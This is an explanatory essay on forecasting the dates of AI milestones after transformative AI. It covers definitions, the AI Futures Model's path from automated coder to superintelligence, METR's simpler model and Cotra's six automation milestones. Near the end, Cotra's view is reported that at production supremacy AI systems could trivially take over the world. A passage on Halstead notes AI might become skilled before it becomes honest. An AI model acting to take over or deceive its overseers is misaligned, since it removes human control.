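# Forecasting the timing of many technological milestones after transformative AI

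## From one arrival date to many milestones

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mostly concern one event, the arrival of machines that can do the intellectual work people do. A smaller literature tries to date what would come after it. Its subjects include AI far beyond any human expert, factories that build more factories without human labour, treatments for most diseases, manufacturing at the molecular scale, probes sent to other stars, and the changes in work, wealth and government that might accompany these developments. AI researchers, economists, philosophers and professional forecasters contribute to this literature, often publishing on blogs and research organisations' websites rather than in journals.

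Early forecasts focused on a single arrival date. Holden Karnofsky's *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* (2021) summarized hundreds of pages of technical reports devoted almost entirely to estimating the year in which transformative AI would arrive. Karnofsky himself put the chance at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Focusing on the date was reasonable when transformative AI was probably decades away, because it helped people decide whether to worry about the subject at all.

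Transformative AI now looks much closer. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind study by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, reports that AI systems have ported a 500,000-line program from one language to another in under two weeks and generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, expects that within a couple of years AI could advance AI research without any people involved, even if it does so clumsily. If she is right, the years after transformative AI arrives are within the period that today's officeholders plan for, so it matters a good deal to them whether those years bring a few better drugs or a rebuilt economy.

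### What makes AI transformative

Karnofsky set out the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where he worked. He roughly defined transformative AI as AI that precipitates a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. He wanted the term to be broad enough to include a system that lacked many human abilities but could still change the world on that scale.

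Since the rough wording leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a detailed version with three conditions, any one of which suffices:

- AI systems could perform every necessary function of human scientists in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- They could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
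- An AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could itself become the main driver of the transition.

These two definitions make it awkward to name a date. The condition about jobs concerns an ability, which people could in principle check by testing the systems, while the rough definition concerns an effect on history, which nobody could confirm until the transition was some way along. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other. A later note from Open Philanthropy, *What Open Philanthropy Means by Transformative AI*, softened the timing further. It forecast that AI might more or less lock in an impact of this size within a few decades, much as the industrial revolution's eventual impact may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of it still lay ahead. So a forecast of "transformative AI by 2036" did not mean that the world would be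 transformed by then. The research group Epoch AI makes this explicit in its own definition, quoted in *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk*, which covers AI that would bring such a change "if deployed widely".

Forecasts also need to specify how large a change they mean. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) finds four published definitions somewhat ambiguous and proposes three levels. Narrowly transformative AI changes one domain in a way that is practically irreversible, as nuclear weapons changed war. Transformative AI does this across most of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI also produces extreme shifts in the measures of human progress, and its only historical comparisons are the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Karnofsky's term, and most forecasts of what comes after AI, belong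 at the radical level. Business writers who call AI transformative usually mean something closer to electricity, so a date forecast for one meaning will mislead readers who have the other in mind.

### Where the count begins

Forecasters need a starting event, which is the AI milestone from which they count the years to later milestones. They have not agreed on which AI milestone to use.

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), describes the five to ten years after what he calls powerful AI. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse set a lower threshold in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They expect something like a century's worth of technological progress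 in a decade once AI "meaningfully substitutes" for human researchers. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues against a bolder claim, that nanotechnology and spacecraft that travel close to the speed of light would follow within a few years of automated AI research. Cotra, whom Epoch AI quotes, estimates a year or two, but she starts counting from a vast population of superhuman AI agents. Economists sometimes define the threshold by production instead. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), transformative AI has arrived when human thinking is no longer essential to output, after which physical capital becomes the scarce input.

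"Five years after" therefore means different years depending on which starting point a person has in mind, and the difference can be large even within one person's views. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives median dates for two possible starting points. The first is parity in AI research, when the leading AI company would do better to dismiss all its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. Its median is early 2031. The second is parity in everything needed to sustain AI and win wars, including mining, construction and manufacturing, with a median of late 2034. Five years after these dates would be early 2036 and late 2039.

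Cotra warns in Planned Obsolescence that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. That holds for definitions as far apart as the two just given, but closer definitions change the forecast less. For example, Redwood Research gives a 30% chance of parity in AI research by the end of 2028, and perhaps 26% for a stricter standard under which losing every human researcher would slow progress by only about 5%.

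Some people think one of these counts has already begun. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Around the start of 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 met that definition. Cotra disagreed in Planned Obsolescence and asked for clearer milestones. So the two would disagree about whether the five years in a forecast for "five years after AGI" have started.

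### Existence, deployment, transformation

Much of this confusion comes from treating an invention and its consequences as one event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, separates three stages. A capability exists once the first system has it, probably inside the company that built that system. Operational deployment comes when people have built the capability into widely used products or ways of working, but broad social effects have yet to appear. The onset of societal transformation comes when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale.

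AI researchers usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists usually forecast when it will transform the economy. Sarma and colleagues point out that one person can therefore predict AGI by 2030 and another no major effect on labour until 2045, and both may be right. The wait between the two stages can be long. American manufacturers adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity gains appeared across the sector. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, since software needs no new factory buildings, and a capable enough AI might help with its own rollout. Electrification seems a fair guide to how slowly firms reorganise, but not to how quickly they can get the technology.

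Sarma and colleagues made their distinction for AGI, but each later milestone has the same three stages. A drug that slows ageing, for example, might exist after one successful trial, reach most patients fifteen years later (an invented figure), and alter pensions and working lives only once a generation had taken it. A forecaster who gives one year for "a cure for ageing" has not said which stage the year refers to, and readers will tend to assume the most dramatic one.

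### Four kinds of milestone

It helps to sort later milestones by what has to happen for them to arrive. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat an intelligence explosion, a technology explosion and an industrial explosion as separate processes, which gives three of the classes below. The fourth class is for milestones that depend on laws, institutions and habits.

Cognitive milestones are levels of AI ability. One is superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The threshold also varies between authors. Genewein and colleagues require a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Progress towards such a system depends on computing power and on how much harder each further improvement becomes. Both grow exponentially, but the first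 speeds progress and the second slows it. A small difference between their growth rates, which is hard to measure in the early years, determines the long-run result.

Scientific milestones are discoveries and working prototypes, such as a therapy that succeeds in a trial or a first molecular machine. More intelligence helps, but much of the time is spent waiting. Amodei observes that cells and animals run at a fixed speed, that experiments often must be done in sequence because each builds on the last, and that some fields lack data. He still thinks that having many more talented researchers could raise the rate of major discoveries in biology tenfold or more.

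Industrial milestones are quantities of physical things, such as a robot workforce that doubles every year. They depend on materials, energy and existing machines, and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* predicts a shortage of such physical capital. Social and institutional milestones, such as the approval of a treatment, the end of most paid work, or a new form of government, require people to consent to them or at least not prevent them. Greater intelligence alone may do little to make a legislature act faster.

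Many projects pass through several classes. A cancer drug belongs to the scientific class until its trials succeed, the institutional class while regulators review it, and the industrial class when manufacturers have to make a billion doses. The classes are useful mainly because they keep a forecaster from applying one speed-up to everything. If research goes ten times faster but trials take as long as ever, the drug will not arrive ten times sooner. Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits in time, for example by developing laboratory methods that replace some animal experiments. He sees the question as how fast this happens "and in what order".

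Epoch AI complains that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become but have mostly not estimated how much work particular technologies would take to develop. Without those estimates, there is little basis for forecasting whether nanotechnology and an interstellar probe would arrive at the same time or at different times.

### What a list of dates leaves out

A joint forecast is a single probability distribution over the dates of several milestones, including how those dates depend on one another. It provides a distribution for the gap in time between any two milestones, the order in which the milestones might arrive, and what an early or late arrival of one implies for the others. A table of median years can be worked out from the joint forecast, but it omits most of what people would want to know and doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the joint forecast.

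A small calculation shows how much is missing. Suppose that technology A has a median arrival five years after the starting event, and technology B seven years after. Let each waiting time be lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.7 in the logarithm. This gives A an 80% chance of arriving between about 2 and 12 years after the start, and B between about 3 and 17. Suppose also that the two times are independent. B comes first when ln T_B is smaller than ln T_A. The difference ln T_B − ln T_A is normal with mean ln 7 − ln 5 ≈ 0.336 and standard deviation 0.7 × √2 ≈ 0.990, so

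P(B before A) = Φ(−0.336 / 0.990) ≈ Φ(−0.34) ≈ 0.37,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The technology with the later median arrives first 37% of the time. A planner who read the table as a sequence, and put off preparing for B until A had appeared, would be caught out in more than a third of cases.

The medians are also misleading on simpler questions. In the same example, the table doesn't show that the median wait is about four years for the first of the two technologies to arrive, whichever it is, and just under nine years for both to exist.

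That result depends heavily on independence. If A and B tend to run early or late together, say with a correlation of 0.8 between the logarithms, the chance of a reversal drops to about 22%. If B cannot be built without A, it drops to zero. Both kinds of link seem likely, since the same AI systems would work on everything and some inventions are tools for making others. Amodei, however, thinks that many, perhaps most, of the major discoveries in biology do not depend on one another. Two forecasters who agree on every median could still disagree strongly about the order because they hold different views about these links.

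Subtracting one median from another does not give the typical gap either. Suppose two steps follow one another, each taking an exponentially distributed time with a median of one year. The median time to finish both is about 2.4 years. Subtracting the first step's median gives 1.4 years for the second step, but its actual median is one year. The result is too high because either step may take much longer than its median, and the later date reflects possible delays in both.

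In Redwood Research's forecast, the medians for parity in AI research and for AI that beats top human experts across the board are about 3.5 years apart, but the median time from one to the other is about 1.75 years, given that parity arrives before 2035. That condition explains part of the difference, because the forecast links early arrival with faster progress afterwards. Still, a reader who subtracted one published median from the other would expect about twice as much time between the two events as the forecaster does.

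Finally, forecasts depend on conditions. A conditional forecast applies only if a stated event or policy occurs, so every gap counted from a starting event is conditional on that event. Other conditions are easier to miss. Redwood Research's dates allow for ordinary regulation but mostly exclude aggressive government action to slow AI down, and Amodei describes a world in which everything goes right. Comparing his gaps with dates that allow for war or a long pause in AI development would mix forecasts about different futures, unless someone first estimated how likely each future was.

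Some milestones may never arrive. Genewein and colleagues caution that even superintelligence might not be able to cure ageing or build a Dyson sphere, a structure that collects most of a star's light. A forecast has to allow for that possibility, which a column of median years doesn't show. A milestone with only a 40% chance of ever happening has no median date, however soon it would come if it did happen.

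## The AI Futures Model: from automated coding to superintelligence

One way to build a joint forecast is to simulate the process that leads to the milestones and record when each happens. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) does this for the cognitive milestones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, leads the project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario AI 2027. His co-author Eli Lifland recalled in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when Kokotajlo began writing it.

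The model follows a leading AI company from the present until its systems approach the limits of intelligence. It has 33 parameters, and Kokotajlo and Lifland each enter their own estimates, so the model yields two forecasts. Data support only some of these estimates, and the authors call the others "intuitive guesses".

### The five milestones

The model divides AI research into coding, which is writing the software for experiments, and research taste, which is choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The first milestones mark when AI takes over each kind of work, and the last two compare AI with people in general.

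- An **automated coder** can replace a company's entire coding staff. If someone brought it back to the present day and gave it 5% of the company's computing power, it would get as much coding done alone as the human coders would without any AI.
- A **superhuman AI researcher** can do this and also has the research taste of the best human researcher, so the company no longer needs human researchers.
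- A **superintelligent AI researcher** is better than the company's best researcher by twice the margin that separates the best from the median.
- A **top-human-expert-dominating AI**, or TED-AI, equals or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of intellectual work. With three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at the same time.
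- A **superintelligence** is better than the best humans by twice the margin that separates them from the median professional, again in nearly every kind of intellectual work.

The model measures these margins in standard deviations. Suppose the best researcher is at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. A superintelligent AI researcher would then have to be 3.1 + 2 × 3.1 = 9.3 standard deviations above the median. In the original settings, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. If the value kept multiplying by 3.7 every 3.1 standard deviations, the AI would get 3.7³, or about 51, times as much as the median researcher. No human researcher has come near that level, so the rule could easily fail there. Even within the human range, the authors checked it only with a survey that got 12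 responses.

The authors also warn that they derive the last two milestones only very roughly, by translating ability at AI research into ability at everything else. This is a weak point for anyone extending the forecast to medicine or manufacturing. The simulation contains no biology or factories, so its date for TED-AI depends on the assumption that skill at improving AI carries over to those fields.

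### How progress feeds back

The central quantity is effective compute, the amount of computing power that today's methods would need to train an equally capable system. It equals actual training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so a company can increase it by buying more chips or by finding better algorithms. The feedback then works as follows:

1. More effective compute means more capable AI, which can do a larger share of coding tasks. The tasks substitute for one another poorly, so those that still need people hold the others back.
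2. Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments the company can run. Extra coding labour helps less and less, because the company has only so many chips to run experiments on.
3. The number of experiments multiplied by research taste gives research effort.
4. Research effort raises software efficiency, although each improvement is harder to find than the last.
5. Higher software efficiency raises effective compute, and the cycle repeats.

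The fourth step has a simple equation. If S is software efficiency and R is research effort, then

dS/dt = R × S^(1−β), so that S grows at the proportional rate R / S^β,

where β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Now suppose that the company's stock of chips stops growing and that coding automation has nothing more to add. Only better taste can then raise R. If taste improves in proportion to S^m, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m−β). When m is larger than β, progress speeds up by itself, which the authors call a taste-only singularity. When m is smaller than β, progress slows down unless the company gets more chips.

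With Lifland's median settings, m is about 0.248 and β about 0.315. Each doubling of AI's contribution to the speed of research then takes 2^(β/m − 1) ≈ 1.2 times as long as the one before, so the median case has no taste-only singularity. But both values are very uncertain. In 38% of Lifland's simulations the doublings get shorter, and in 17% they shorten at least as quickly as in the model behind AI 2027, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the last.

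Simulation runs without a taste-only singularity can still reach superintelligence, some of them quickly, because the company's chips keep accumulating. In the slower runs, the intelligence explosion fizzles out, and superintelligence arrives only after computing power has grown further.

The equations describe how quickly effective compute grows, but not how much of it an automated coder needs. To estimate that, the authors first used time horizons, which METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses to track progress. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The authors extended the trend in time horizons and guessed what horizon an automated coder would need. They also allowed for horizons to grow faster than exponentially. They reasoned that a system able to outperform people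 at tasks of any length has an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches.

### One run, five dates

Each simulation draws a value for every parameter, then steps the equations forward and records the date on which the AI meets each milestone's definition, so a single run produces a complete sequence of dates. The model calculates the gap between automated coding and superintelligence from the same parameter values that determine when automated coding arrives, rather than taking the gap as an input.

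For example, if a run draws a high value for how quickly taste improves with effective compute, that shortens both the wait from automated coder to superhuman AI researcher and the wait from there to superintelligence. A forecaster who estimated the two waits separately would miss this link unless they added it themselves. With thousands of runs, a forecaster can estimate the chance that superintelligence follows within a year of automated coding by counting the runs in which it does.

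Early arrival goes with short gaps in this model. Among runs that reached a superhuman coder (a somewhat stronger version of the automated coder) in 2027, 35% had doublings that shortened faster than in the AI 2027 model, about twice the share among all runs. Part of the link exists because some parameters make automation more powerful both before and after the milestone. The rest comes from the authors' assumption that fast improvement in coding tends to go with fast improvement in taste.

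The link is therefore partly an assumption, and Kokotajlo isn't sure that it is right. He argues that a late arrival of automated coding could bring an extremely fast takeoff, because companies will by then have accumulated vast computing power and the first methods to cross the threshold will probably use it wastefully, leaving a lot of room for quick improvement. Redwood Research's forecast also ties early arrival to faster progress afterwards, but two groups having similar intuitions doesn't settle the matter. If Kokotajlo's argument is correct, a government that expected a late start to come with a slow takeoff would have much less time than it planned for.

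### The medians and the gaps

With Lifland's settings, the December 2025 model gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder. Lifland moved his own median to mid-2032, mostly because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes. He also thought shortages of training data might slow progress. His 10th percentile was mid-2027 and his 90th was 2085.

Lifland adjusted the takeoff in the opposite direction. The model gave a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of automated coding and a 43% chance within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%. The model leaves out AI that designs and manufactures chips, as well as automation of the wider economy, and both could matter a good deal if the takeoff lasted more than a year. He also thought that a company with plenty of AI labour might switch to research that needs less computing power.

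These adjustments are large. The median simulation with Lifland's settings took about five years to get from automated coder to superintelligence, whereas Lifland's own median was about two years and Kokotajlo's was about a year and a half. So the short gaps quoted from this work come from the forecasters' judgement at least as much as from the simulation. Kokotajlo calls the model the best available account of an intelligence explosion, but he doesn't much trust its dates for automated coding and trusts its takeoff forecasts even less.

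The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the medians for TED-AI. Three months later, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved every date forward.

| Forecaster and date of forecast | Median for automated coder | Median for TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, around New Year 2026 | late 2029 | December 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | mid-2028 | about mid-2029 |
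| Lifland, around New Year 2026 | 2032 | January 2035 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | mid-2030 | about mid-2033 |

The April figures for TED-AI are approximate because the update gives a shift of about a year and a half, not new dates. The two men were still about four years apart on TED-AI, although they used the same equations and discussed the same evidence.

### Why the dates moved

The largest revision came before any of these. With median settings, the model published alongside AI 2027 predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicted December 2031. About two of the five years came from changes in how the model treats AI's help with research before coding is fully automated. The old model had implicitly assumed that software improvements don't get harder to find, and a bug had exaggerated how much intermediate systems would speed up research. Slower growth in chips and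 staff, the need for computing power to run experiments, and updated estimates of other parameters, mainly those for time horizons, each added about a year. The forecasters acknowledge that these improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence did.

New evidence mattered more in April. After METR released revised time horizons and results for new systems, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Nobody has measured how long a horizon would be enough, so this change relied more on judgment.

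The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, tries to get around this problem with two more methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the authors prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the authors assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at the automated coder. This gives

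5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21 months,

or around May 2028. If today's uplift were 4, as a survey of Anthropic's staff suggests, the answer would be about 13 months. With an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, it would be about 44 months. So uncertainty about how much AI helps programmers *today* is enough to move the date by two and a half years.

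One reader of the update objected to extrapolating a speed-up, because even if programmers work twenty times faster with AI, the AI may not be able to do anything useful without them. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that the share of coding tasks AI can do rises towards 105%, so that at some point it passes 100% and people become unnecessary. This assumes that AI will eventually do every coding task, but gives no evidence for it.

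Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three methods, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the methods aren't fully independent. The same person guessed the parameters for all three, and the authors admit they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he chose his uplift settings.

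Overall, the August update shortened the forecasts slightly. A reader remarked that Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was now less than two and a half years away, which would put it in early 2029 at the latest, while Lifland's was no closer than before. Lifland agreed that his was still about as many years away and called the situation somewhat concerning. Brendan Halstead, who gave his own forecast for the first time in August, put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. With his settings, the model had produced 70% and nearly 90%.

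### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and its precise forecasts can depend on one that is poorly understood. Thomas Kwa identified this parameter in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026. It controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the one before. Changing it could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubts that anyone can estimate it precisely, because it is unclear what very long time horizons mean. The model's switch towards coding uplift in August 2026 answers much of this criticism.

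Kwa's own model has eight parameters and took him about 15 hours to build and write up. It doesn't use time horizons, and it doesn't separate coding from research taste. Instead it has one quantity, f, the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. People do only the remaining tasks, so their labour goes 1/(1 − f) times as far. Software efficiency then follows

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β),

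where L is human labour, C is computing power, and α and ζ measure how much each of them contributes. As effective compute grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it.

Kwa's median forecast is that AI will do 99% of AI research tasks in 2032. In most runs of his model, research output grows between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035. He chose several assumptions to make progress slower, including the one that rules out full automation. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless AI progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. By a wall he means something like slower growth in chips and staff from about 2030, no new architectures, and no further way for companies to turn money into better performance.

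That confidence may be too high, because the parameter ranges are educated guesses drawn partly from other forecasters' models, and Kwa can't test the model on the past because AI did very little AI research before 2025. Still, the AI Futures Project's dates for automated research don't seem to depend on the more complex parts of its model.

The agreement doesn't extend to superintelligence. Kwa applies his model only to the period before AI takes over research, because it doesn't include the superhuman research taste that would drive progress afterwards. The feedback in his model can't sustain itself at any values in his parameter ranges. When f is close to 1, the factor (1 / (1 − f))^α grows roughly as S^(αv), where v measures how quickly better AI turns into more automation. In those ranges, αv is at most about 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so ideas get harder to find faster than automation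 can compensate, and growth in chips and staff has to make up the difference.

Kwa's model therefore reaches nearly automated research in the early 2030s through steady growth in computing power, without any runaway process. This suggests that AI could transform research even without the explosion in its own software that people often treat as necessary for major change. A runaway process would mainly affect how long the later gaps are.

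### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Estimates of how much AI already speeds up its own development differ widely. A METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR thought these figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated a speedup factor of 1.7 for all labour in AI research. In Anthropic's April 2026 staff survey on the model Mythos Preview, the average speedup factor for coding was 4. Kwa assumed that in January 2026 AI could do a quarter to a half of AI research tasks, which implies a factor of 1.33 to 2.

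Anthropic staff reported an uplift of 1.25 with an earlier model and 4 about seven months later, which would mean that uplift minus 1 was doubling every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to about three and a half months because Mythos Preview was ahead of the company's usual trend. The two surveys also aren't quite comparable, since the earlier figure is the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean. Staff probably overestimate the uplift as well, although a constant bias would distort the trend less than the level.

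Faster programmers don't speed up AI progress by the same factor, because researchers also need chips to run their experiments. Kwa's ranges put the exponent α in his equation between about 0.1 and 0.35, so doubling the effectiveness of labour multiplies research output by 2^0.1 to 2^0.35, a gain of 7% to 27%. Even if Anthropic's fourfold figure applied to all research labour, the gain would be only about 15% to 62%. At 99% automation, human labour would be a hundred times as effective, and research output would be 1.6 to 5 times what it would be without automation. On these numbers, this feedback still contributes only a little to AI progress.

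Whether this feedback could sustain itself depends on how its strength changes as AI improves. Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that, once AI automates AI research, feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Under Lifland's median settings, it would fall a little short without more chips. The conclusions differ partly because Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* relies mainly on past gains in software efficiency, whereas the AI Futures Project tries to estimate how quickly AI's research taste improves.

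Evidence about research taste is only beginning to appear. P-Zero Research, a new evaluation group, has preliminary, unpublished results suggesting that Claude Opus 5 matches human experts on tasks where evaluators can check the quality of a research choice. Lifland responded by raising his estimate of how quickly taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 in the model's units. Kokotajlo already used 3 and saw no reason to change it. Checkable tasks may not be representative, since it often takes months to learn whether the most valuable research decisions were right. In December 2025 Kokotajlo expected little evidence about takeoff over the following year and thought choosing the right kind of model mattered more than refining its numbers.

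### What could slow the later steps

The December model left out the time a company needs to train a new system before it gets the full benefit of a better algorithm. The August version simulates this training run explicitly, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and a very fast takeoff less likely. The modelers suspect that they have overlooked similar steps. To allow for this, Halstead gives a 25% chance that some unknown sequence of tasks makes the wait from automated coder to TED-AI at least six months. He also caps the longest waits in many of his runs at ten, five or two years, because automated chip design and production would probably shorten them.

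Another possible obstacle, according to Halstead, is that AI systems might become technically skilled faster than they become reliable and honest, in which case a company would have to keep checking their work. Past trends in uplift already reflect some of this checking, but more could be needed as the systems take on more of the research.

The AI Futures Model, like Genewein and colleagues' *From AGI to ASI*, sets computing power against the growing difficulty of each improvement. With m at 0.248 and β at 0.315, research taste alone does not outpace that difficulty, but it would if m were a third higher. Nobody can yet measure either number that accurately, so takeoff could plausibly take a few months or many years.

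The forecast does not account for political delays. Until August, the authors had not made clear whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some of them had been assuming the opposite of what their documentation implied. All their dates now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who thinks a pause or strict regulation is likely should expect later dates.

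The model's last milestone is superintelligence. A reader of the August update asked how long AI would then take to cure diseases or reverse ageing. One of the authors replied that they had put much less effort into such predictions because they considered them less relevant to decisions.

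## Cotra's six milestones: when AI no longer needs people

The AI Futures Model doesn't model factories, so it can't be used to predict when AI systems could make their own chips and electricity. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, covers this in her 2026 Planned Obsolescence post *Six Milestones for AI Automation*. She asks how much output a sector would lose if every human stopped working in it.

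Until now the answer has been 100% in every major sector. A modern farm has tractors, seed drills and combine harvesters, but they would all stand idle if nobody operated them. Cotra defines three thresholds beyond this point:

- **Adequacy** is the first time the loss from removing the humans falls below 100%. The machines can just barely produce something by themselves.
- **Parity** is the first time that removing the AIs would cost more than removing the humans.
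- **Supremacy** is the first time that removing the humans would raise output.

Chess passed the third threshold some time ago. Someone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would now use only computers. A human with a computer partner can still draw against another computer, but only by letting the partner choose every move.

### Why the two losses don't add up to 100%

Suppose an AI company's staff and its AI systems together make 100 units of research progress a year. The figures below are invented, and each row starts again from that total.

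| Stage | AIs alone | Humans alone | Loss from removing humans | Loss from removing AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 | 100% | 40% |
| Just past adequacy | 5 | 40 | 95% | 60% |
| Just past parity | 30 | 29 | 70% | 71% |
| Supremacy | 102 | 2 | −2% | 98% |

In the first row the losses add up to 140%, and in the second to 155%. To see why, let Y be the joint output, Y_A the output of the AIs alone and Y_H the output of the humans alone. The two losses are 1 − Y_A/Y and 1 − Y_H/Y, so their sum is

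2 − (Y_A + Y_H)/Y.

The two losses add up to 100% only when Y_A + Y_H = Y, meaning that neither side makes the other more productive. When they do help each other, their joint output exceeds the sum of their separate outputs, and the losses add up to more than 100%. In farming, an extreme case, removing the people would eliminate all output, and Cotra thinks that removing the machines would probably eliminate well over 90% of it.

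Parity requires only that Y_A be larger than Y_H, and both can be small. If the AIs alone could produce 6 units and the humans alone 5, the company would have passed parity, but losing its staff would still reduce its progress by 94%. Cotra expects humans to remain better at many important subtasks when parity arrives. Her older milestone, "full automation of AI R&D", is met when dismissing the technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%, and she places it somewhat beyond parity.

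Under Redwood Research's version of parity, a company that loses its AI still has the AI systems that were available in 2020. This makes little difference in AI research, because those systems weren't much help there. In manufacturing, the rule is useful because it makes clear that the company keeps its older robots.

### The six dates

Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and AI production, the two sectors she expects to set the pace for all the others. AI production covers chips, chip factories, the machines inside those factories, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI systems. Redwood Research reports her medians for the two parity milestones. The other dates below are approximate because they are based on her descriptions of the time between milestones.

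| Milestone | Cotra's date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Research adequacy | by about 2028 | "the next couple years" |
| Research parity | early 2030 | median |
| Research supremacy | by about early 2031 | within a year of research parity |
| Production adequacy | about 2031 to mid-2032 | after research supremacy, before production parity |
| Production parity | mid-2032 | median |
| Production supremacy | after mid-2032 | follows production parity |

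She gives little argument for the first gap, beyond expecting AI to keep improving. For the second, she argues that research parity would in effect raise the number of AI researchers from thousands to millions, which would speed up progress massively. But a shortage of chips for experiments would limit the speedup. In the ranges that Thomas Kwa used for METR's simpler model, a thousandfold increase in research labour multiplies research output by only about 2 to 11 if computing power stays fixed. Even the lower figure would matter a great deal, but it makes a one-year wait look optimistic.

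The move from research to production depends on how quickly AI learns. Cotra thinks the systems at the end of this process could learn new skills, including mining, electrical engineering, chipmaking and robot control, from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. Reaching all three production milestones would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

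She gave a similar account to Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025. She expected AI to beat the best human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. This AI could at first direct human workers to build its robots, and perhaps one or two years later it might run the factories, repairs and raw material supply it depends on. She was very uncertain about how hard this would be.

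Cotra argues that by production supremacy, humans would be worse than useless in any physical contest whose outcome an outsider could judge, such as mining ore or launching something into space. Armies would be fully automated, and AI systems could trivially take over the world if they tried.

In March 2026, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the software forecasts she had made that January were much too conservative. She also observed that the longer a project is, the more easily people can divide it into pieces. An AI might therefore complete a year's work without being able to stay on course for a year. Dividing work this way helps most with software, so it gives less reason to move the production dates earlier.

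### A threshold nobody would notice

AI systems might reach research adequacy without anyone knowing, because no company would hand its research over to systems that could only just keep it going. A company that did so would lose nearly all its progress. Cotra believes today's agents would get stuck within weeks if left alone. Yet she wouldn't be completely shocked to learn they had already reached adequacy, since tens of thousands of them writing terrible code might advance the field a little over several years.

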